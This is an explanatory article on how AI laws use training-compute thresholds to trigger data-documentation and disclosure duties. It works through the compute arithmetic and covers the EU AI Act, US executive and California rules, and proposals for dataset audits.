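# Compute thresholds as triggers for data governance duties in AI regulation

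## Training compute, training data and the idea of a trigger

A compute threshold is a legally specified amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers whose models pass the threshold have duties that other developers do not. Many of those duties concern safety testing, security and incident reporting, but some laws and proposals also use compute to decide who must document their training data, keep records of it or open it to an audit. Concerns about training data are about its contents, including whose work and private details it contains and what a model might learn from it that nobody wanted it to learn. Compute measures only the amount of arithmetic done in training, so it is not obvious why a legislator would use it to address those concerns.

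### The arithmetic of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This work consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, and engineers call each one a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The operations per second that chip makers advertise would correspond to the car's speed.

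*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with a single NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. One chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The usual estimate is

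C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. The 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so four more. The estimate ignores the part of the cost that grows with the length of text the model handles at one time, which was small for the models of 2020.

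For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the same figure in *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models.

D counts tokens processed, so a text that the developer feeds through the model twice counts twice, and D can be larger than the dataset. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, N is the number of parameters active for a given token, often a small fraction of the total.

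### From operations to tokens

Because D is in the formula, compute carries some information about how much data a developer used, but estimating that amount requires an assumption about the ratio of tokens to parameters. The classic assumption comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which describes training over 400 models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the combination that gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. The paper found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and its results became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. To test the finding, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

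With D = 20N, the estimate becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120 and D is twenty times N. The table applies these formulas to 10^23 and 10^25, which European Union law uses, and to 10^26, which American rules have used.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Tokens, at 400 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
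| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 26 trillion |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 82 trillion |

The third column agrees well with Hoffmann and colleagues' published projections, which pair 5.9 trillion tokens with just under 10^25 FLOP and 21.2 trillion with 1.27 × 10^26. Data grows only with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute goes with ten times the tokens.

The last column is there because developers now train on far more data per parameter than the 2022 rule recommends. The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but a developer with many users also has to pay to run the model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train a small model on much more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation and puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. An August 2025 summary in Epoch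 AI's *Open-weight models* found that the ratio of tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and that recent models used about 20 times the 2022 ratio, which is why the column uses 400 tokens per parameter. The summary covers models whose parameters anyone can download, so the trend among closed models may differ. The best ratio is also not constant. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 results, notes that other researchers have confirmed that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion, but it also cites a finding that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

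The same amount of compute can correspond to very different amounts of data, and a model trained with less compute can even use more data. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens using 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 405B but not Qwen2.5-72B, although the Qwen model processed more text. It would also cover NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP but half as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, but only the larger model exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

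Newer models also differ more in training compute than in the amount of training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger has 49 billion active parameters and processed 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller has 13 billion and processed 32 trillion. The 6ND estimate gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model and 2.5 × 10^24 for the smaller, an almost fourfold difference. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with at most 16 billion active parameters that processed 45 trillion tokens, about a third more data than the larger V4 model, with less than half the compute.

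Compute is a loose guide to the volume of training data but carries no information about its contents. Training on a token takes 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters, whether the token comes from a licensed textbook or a leaked medical record. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a collection of web pages and on GitHub code, and in both cases data and parameters again had to grow in step.

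### What data duties are for

Data governance duties are legal duties to document training data, keep records of it, publish summaries of it, filter it, secure it, or let an auditor examine it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes the wider field of data governance as the means to "monitor, regulate, and control data throughout the AI development pipeline".

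The duties address several harms. One is copyright infringement, when developers copy protected works without permission; Hausenloy and colleagues mention the allegation that NVIDIA scraped YouTube videos for training. Another is loss of privacy, because web text contains many personal details and attackers have extracted pieces of training text from finished models. Skewed data can also teach a model to treat groups of people unequally. Other data can give a model dangerous knowledge or behaviour, such as material that helps with designing biological weapons or attacking computer systems, or text that someone has planted to make the model misbehave. Hausenloy and colleagues focus mainly on this last group, and they acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful. For example, a model may need to be trained on racist text to recognise it.

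Much of the dispute over compute triggers arises because these harms do not all relate to compute in the same way. Dangerous capabilities tend to increase with scale, so a large model may be able to use a virology manual that a small one could do little with. Copyright is different, because copying a novel to train a small model is still copying. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but accept that risks to copyright and privacy arise at any level of compute. They write that the duties meant to counter these risks should apply to all general-purpose models.

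However, Hoffmann and colleagues point out that as web datasets grow, the amount of toxic, biased and private material in them grows too, even if its share stays the same. A developer with 20 trillion tokens probably holds more people's personal details than one with 1 trillion. It is less clear whether the extra volume makes the finished model worse. When the same team generated 25,000 unprompted samples from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity, the average was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, which was trained on about a quarter as much text. This comparison is inconclusive because both models were trained on text from the same collection and the test covered only one harm, but it does not support the idea that volume alone is the problem.

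### Trigger and measure of risk

A measure of risk rises with the expected harm, so a regulator could use it to decide how strict to be, whereas a trigger only determines whether a duty applies. Triggers are common in law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates, although reaching that number does not suddenly make it dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite this example and also the practice of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk only if it does.

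One proposal would use training compute as an "initial filter" for AI models, an easy first test that picks out the few that deserve a closer look. Evaluators would then examine what those models can do, and the results, rather than the compute figure, would determine which safeguards the developer must maintain.

Compute is a suitable trigger partly because it is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's specifications or from records of chip use. It can also be estimated before training begins, since developers plan N and D before starting a run that costs millions of dollars. An early estimate is especially useful for data duties because it is much easier to record where a text came from while collecting it than to reconstruct its origin a year later. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, since a cloud company that rents out chips can see how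 much a customer uses without seeing the model or the data.

Compute also tracks the developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, at optimistic 2024 prices and counting only the chips for the final run, so a threshold in that range does not affect most universities and small firms. Compute is also harder to manipulate than test results, because a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model.

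*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined existing regimes, including those of the EU and the United States, and found that they rely on compute figures that developers report. None had set up an independent technical means of checking those figures. Regulators could build a system for cloud companies to verify them, but for now the filter depends on honest reporting.

A larger difficulty is that compute is only loosely tied to risk. Heim and Koessler describe the connection as a chain. More compute lowers a model's prediction error in a fairly regular way. Lower error usually brings greater abilities, though with jumps and exceptions. Greater abilities can bring greater harm, but how much depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Each link is imperfect, and they conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. When they compare possible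 metrics, they rate the correlation with risk as "medium" for both training compute and the amount and quality of training data. Compute comes out ahead because it is easier to measure, which justifies using it as a filter but not as a measure of harm.

Training compute has since become an even less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute spent on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, and the computation a model uses while answering both matter more than they did. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in a system that reasons at greater length or tries many answers.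 Even so, the paper keeps compute thresholds as "a useful pre-screen", and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler argue that the duties it triggers should be limited: the cruder the metric, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties should be. This supports asking a developer for records or disclosure about training data based on compute alone. It gives much less support to ordering the removal of part of a dataset, since whoever gives that order should know what the dataset contains.

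### A dataset report to a government auditor

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a duty of the first kind. Developers above a certain threshold, along with companies that sell data, would have to disclose the datasets used in pre-training and later stages to a government auditor, including their sources and how the developer filtered them. The proposal does not specify the threshold. It refers to SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that defined the models it covered by training compute, and elsewhere to "some monetary threshold" that would spare smaller companies. Since cost and compute rise together, a monetary threshold and a compute threshold would select much the same developers.

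They want disclosure because data is hard to control. Anyone who can access a text online can copy it and leave few traces, whereas large-scale computing needs buildings full of chips. An auditor who sees the datasets can ask whether the developer obtained them legitimately. The proposal has three phases. In the first, people who publish sensitive material would plant hidden markers in it to find out how much of it ends up in training sets without permission. Reporting would begin in the second phase, and compulsory filtering would follow in the third only if it proved necessary.

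In this scheme, the compute threshold only determines who must report. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP under a threshold of 10^25. One has licensed its text and screened it for laboratory protocols; the other has taken pirated books and screened nothing. Both have the same duty to report, and an auditor cannot tell from the compute figure which company did which. The report is meant to show this, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect governments to need new expertise to interpret it. That need is another argument for a threshold, because a small staff can study a dozen reports far more closely than a thousand.

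The filter makes a more serious error when it misses a problematic dataset than when it flags a clean one. A developer whose clean data is flagged loses some time on paperwork. But if a third company trains on the same pirated books with 10^24 FLOP, it files no report, and no later step in the scheme would alert the auditor to its dataset.

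## How European Union law attaches data duties to compute

European Union law uses two compute thresholds to help determine the duties of AI model providers. A model that generates language, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP usually counts as a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document the training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider then has further duties, nearly all about safety. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, while the 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's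 executive, published in July 2025.

The European Parliament and Council amended the 2024 Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly changed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose models and set out their providers' duties.

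A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider may be based anywhere. A model can be on the market even if it is free to download.

### The 10^23 criterion

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one because the Commission did not think it feasible to list every ability such a model should have. Under the "indicative criterion", a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but chose it partly because one number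 avoids separate thresholds for model size and the amount of training data.

The 10^23 FLOP figure goes back to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission's experts looked at eight small models to see how much compute that implies. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, these models had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND estimate, a model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The criterion therefore fits small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

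*EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, recounts that the Commission had proposed a figure ten times lower, 10^22 FLOP, when it consulted the public in April 2025. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because universities and non-profit groups had trained the example models below that level purely for research, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is above the draft figure but below the final one.

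Under the guidelines, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well, and a model above that threshold is not if its abilities are narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only generates music from text prompts. It falls outside the definition, so its developer would not have to publish a summary of its training content under the Act, however many recordings the developer had copied. Copyright law would still apply, but musicians would have to find out by other means whether their work was in the dataset.

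The 10^23 threshold has less legal weight than the 10^25 threshold because the guidelines that set it are not binding. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What every provider must record

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties:

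- to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities can request
- to give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content used for training

All four concern data at least in part. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe the type and provenance of the data and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. It must also give the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and describe any measures for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The same document includes the training compute, so an official can compare the size of the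 training run with the description of the data.

These duties require providers to describe their data, but Annex XI sets no standard that the data must meet. A provider that filtered very little could comply by saying so. The annex requires the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a provider could give a shorter account of a small model than of a large one. Neither the annex nor the guidelines give a compute figure below which a shorter account is enough.

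Detecting bias in an AI model sometimes requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which allows providers of AI models to process such data in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases likely to harm people's safety or rights. Providers must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require providers to look for bias.

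Companies that build on a model receive less information about its data. Annex XII, which the European Commission publishes online as *Annex 12*, covers the type and provenance of the data and how it was curated, but not the number of data points or the methods for detecting bias.

The copyright policy comes closest to limiting what a provider may put into its dataset. EU law allows copying lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. A provider must use state-of-the-art technology to identify these reservations, and must comply with them. It can write a single policy for all its models.

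Providers may follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the items from Annexes XI and XII and marks who should receive each one. Providers that stay outside the code must show compliance in another way, such as by analysing the gaps between their own measures and those in the code. The European Commission warns that these providers may receive more requests for information.

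### The public summary

The summary is the only one of these records that is public. Providers fill in a standard form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three parts and covers all stages of training, from the first large run to later fine-tuning.

The general part identifies the provider, the model, any earlier model it is based on, and the date it came onto the EU market. The provider ticks the kinds of data it used and a size band for each. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The image bands divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and the audio and video bands at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The bands are so wide that a developer with 12 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one with 40 trillion. The provider also describes the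 types of content, such as fiction, press articles or source code, and the languages covered, and gives the date it last collected data.

The second part lists the sources, and the level of detail varies a good deal:

| Source of data | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether any licences exist, and the kinds of data they cover |
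| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider scraped | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; collection dates; types of site; a list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it; information on any other models used |
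| Anything else | A description, for example of digitised books or material from human labellers |

The Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contract and already know about it. The form requires more detail about synthetic data. Otherwise, a provider could avoid disclosing scraped text by training one model on it, having that model write new text, and training a second model on the result. The provider may therefore have to describe the data used to train the first model, even if that model never went on sale.

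The form's own size cut-offs depend on data or company size instead of compute. A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text, that the provider used for training, so a provider can have at most 33 large datasets of each kind. The cut-off rises with the total amount of that data. A developer with 2 trillion tokens of public text must name any dataset over 60 billion tokens, while one with 10 trillion can describe datasets of up to 300 billion tokens in general terms. Providers must measure a dataset after filtering and may not split it to get under the cut-off.

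For scraped pages, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A small company could use the shorter list even if it trained with a great deal of compute. The form gives the owner of an unlisted website no right to an answer when they ask about their site. The Commission only recommends that providers reply in good faith.

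In the last part of the form, the provider need only describe in general terms how it respected copyright reservations and what it did to keep illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the data.

The provider must publish the form on its website by the day the model enters the EU market. If it keeps training the model on new data, it updates the form every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 17 July 2026, is a completed example.

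### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and any other work that makes the model more capable before release. The Commission can adjust the figure.

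The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. They should notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep track of compute throughout the model's life. A notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider arrived at it.

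The presumption is rebuttable, so the provider can argue that its model should not be in the tier. It has to supply evidence, including actual or forecast test results, and the Commission will accept only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include any other information that bears on the model's abilities, such as the number of training examples and the techniques used to curate the data. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

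A rebuttal may become easier for models only slightly above the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve, while the threshold stays the same until someone changes it. The provider has to comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. They can return if the facts change or the information behind the decision turns out to be wrong.

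The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include "the quality or size of the data set" and training compute, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive.

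Annex XIII is the only place in these rules where the dataset can help determine a model's tier. This could matter for a model like Qwen2.5-72B, which has a very large dataset but is below 10^25 FLOP. However, the Commission would treat the dataset as evidence of the model's capability, because a large, carefully chosen dataset tends to produce a strong model. Pirated books or medical records in the dataset would count towards designation only so far as they affect the model's capabilities or impact.

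A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and must give new reasons.

### Safety duties and data duties

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that the higher tier adds. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The extra documentation that Annex XI requires covers evaluations, adversarial testing and the structure of the system, but includes no new item on training data.

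For a company that does not release its model's parameters, crossing the 10^25 threshold adds no separate data duty, because the company already had to produce the documentation, the copyright policy and the public summary. Crossing it may still affect data duties indirectly. The account of the data may have to be fuller because the model is larger and riskier. A serious risk assessment could also lead the provider to re-examine its dataset, since it must assess risks that arise during development, but the Act leaves the provider to work out what that means for the data.

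Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from keeping the technical documentation and informing companies that build on the model, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on use. This exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so the provider of an open model must document its training data once the model's training compute crosses 10^25 floating-point operations.

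To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A ban on commercial use or a clause requiring large companies to obtain a separate licence therefore disqualifies the model. The provider must not charge for access, but it can sell optional support.

The case for the exception is that open models help research and are already transparent. The transparency argument is weak for data, because anyone can inspect an open model's parameters, but they do not reveal which texts the model was trained on or where those texts came from. The Commission accepts this in its guidelines and gives it as the reason open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary. The same reasoning would support requiring the provenance and curation records in Annex XI, but the exception waives them along with the rest of the technical documentation.

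Suppose a company outside the EU trains two language models on the same 20 trillion tokens. One has 42 billion parameters and takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The other has 167 billion and takes 2 × 10^25. In 2026, the company releases both as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters, under a licence that qualifies for the exception.

| Duty | Model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
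|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including data provenance, curation, number of data points and bias detection | No | Yes |
| Data information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

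The company used the same dataset for both models, but only the larger model triggers the duty to keep a detailed record of that dataset for the authorities. The company would probably write the record once, and it would also cover the smaller model's data. A company that trained only the 42-billion-parameter model would have no such duty. The AI Office could still request information under its general power, but the company might have to reconstruct the answer years after it collected the data.

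The legal trigger for the documentation duty is systemic-risk status, which models usually acquire through compute. Two Commission decisions could therefore reverse the result. If the Commission accepted the company's rebuttal of the presumption for the larger model, the open-source exception would apply again and the duty would lapse. If it designated the smaller model as having systemic risk, the duty would begin at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

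The exception also means that a model trained with more compute can require less documentation. A start-up that sells access to a closed model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP has to prepare the full account of its data, while the company with the open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much compute, is exempt from doing so.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider, so the guidelines again set a compute threshold. The company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule does not apply to the original provider, whose further training counts as part of the same model and who must update the existing records.

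A company that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model has data duties only for the modification. It must document the new training data, apply its copyright policy to them, and publish a summary of them that names the original model. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is too, and the company must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

For the model with 42 billion parameters, the threshold of a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company trains all the parameters in the usual way, each token takes as much compute as it did in the original run, so the company would need 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of the original dataset, to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. One of its arguments for the rule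 is that a modification this large will probably involve a significant amount of data, which makes the copyright policy and the summary relevant.

However, a small dataset can also raise serious concerns. Suppose a recruitment firm trains the same model on 2 billion tokens of old job applications. That takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.01 per cent of the original compute, so the firm has no data duties as a model provider. Yet the applications are full of personal details and may reflect years of biased hiring.

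Companies that do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. For the 42-billion-parameter model, this lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 130 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what it would otherwise be. The open-source exception makes companies more likely to need this fallback, because an exempt provider does not have to record its compute in technical documentation. A company that builds on the model could then become a provider sooner because the original provider did not publish its compute.

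### Data duties that depend on use

The recruitment firm may still have data duties under Article 10 of the Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. The Act defines these systems by their purpose or by the product they belong to, not by compute. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use whether the system uses a large language model or a simple statistical model that runs on a laptop.

Article 10 also goes further than Annex XI by requiring training, validation and testing data to meet quality criteria. For example, developers must consider where and in what setting people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Data from job applications in one country might not suit a hiring tool in another. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its provider does not know all the settings in which others will use it. The Act requires providers of general-purpose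 models to describe their data, and leaves it to the developer of the high-risk system to determine whether data suit a particular purpose.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these quality rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until then, the Act's data duties for general-purpose models apply without the quality rules meant to complement them.

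### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to change its practices or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can face a fine in this range for a faulty summary of training content, even if its model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

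Providers of models that came onto the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. If some information about the data is lost, or recovering it would take disproportionate effort, they may leave gaps in the summary as long as they state and justify them.

The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the summary correctly, but it does not check the dataset work by work. A rightsholder who finds a website listed in the summary and suspects infringement has to pursue the claim under copyright law.

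## How American and Korean laws combine or separate compute and data duties

American and Korean laws use training compute mainly to decide who must manage catastrophic risk. The usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and several laws also set conditions on the developer's revenue or the cost of training. Both countries also require developers to disclose training data, but those duties depend on other facts, such as whether a developer offers its system to the public or what people use it for.

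### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general models using more than 10^26 operations. The order counted both integer operations (calculations on whole numbers) and floating-point operations, and it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

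The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model's parameters, and the results of adversarial tests. They did not have to describe the training data, so officials would not necessarily have learned what data a company would use to train a very large model.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a second reporting duty in the order, for large computing clusters. It covered single data centres with very fast internal networks and a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

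President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any released model had crossed its main threshold of 10^26 operations. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Companies could still have owed reports before the revocation because the duty covered planned training.

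### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's SB 1047 combined the same compute threshold with a cost threshold. In one version of the bill, described in an analysis by the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the training compute also had to cost more than $100 million, as assessed by the developer using average cloud prices at the start of training. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body would have set the compute thresholds, but the $100 million condition for newly trained models would have stayed.

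At first, the two conditions would have covered much the same models, since 10^26 operations cost $70–100 million according to an estimate Harned cites. But as computing gets cheaper, the cost condition becomes the stricter of the two. If prices halved, the same run would cost $35–50 million, and a developer could use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write a safety and security protocol, keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available plus five years, record their test results, and hire an independent auditor every year. These records and audits concerned the protocol, and the bill did not require developers to list their datasets. The dataset report that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would therefore have been a new duty even for the models the bill covered.

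Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same month, he signed AB 2013, a training-data law with no compute threshold.

### California's separate laws on safety and data

California sets compute-based duties and data duties in separate laws. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets safety duties for developers of very large models. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, regardless of the model's size. Both laws have applied since 1 January 2026.

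SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model.

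Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report has seven basic items:

- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

None of them concerns training data.

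A developer has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects unreleased model parameters from theft. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of its models.

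SB 53 can still affect data indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If it commits in the framework to removing instructions for growing dangerous pathogens from its training data, it must do so. A developer whose framework doesn't cover data has no such duty.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

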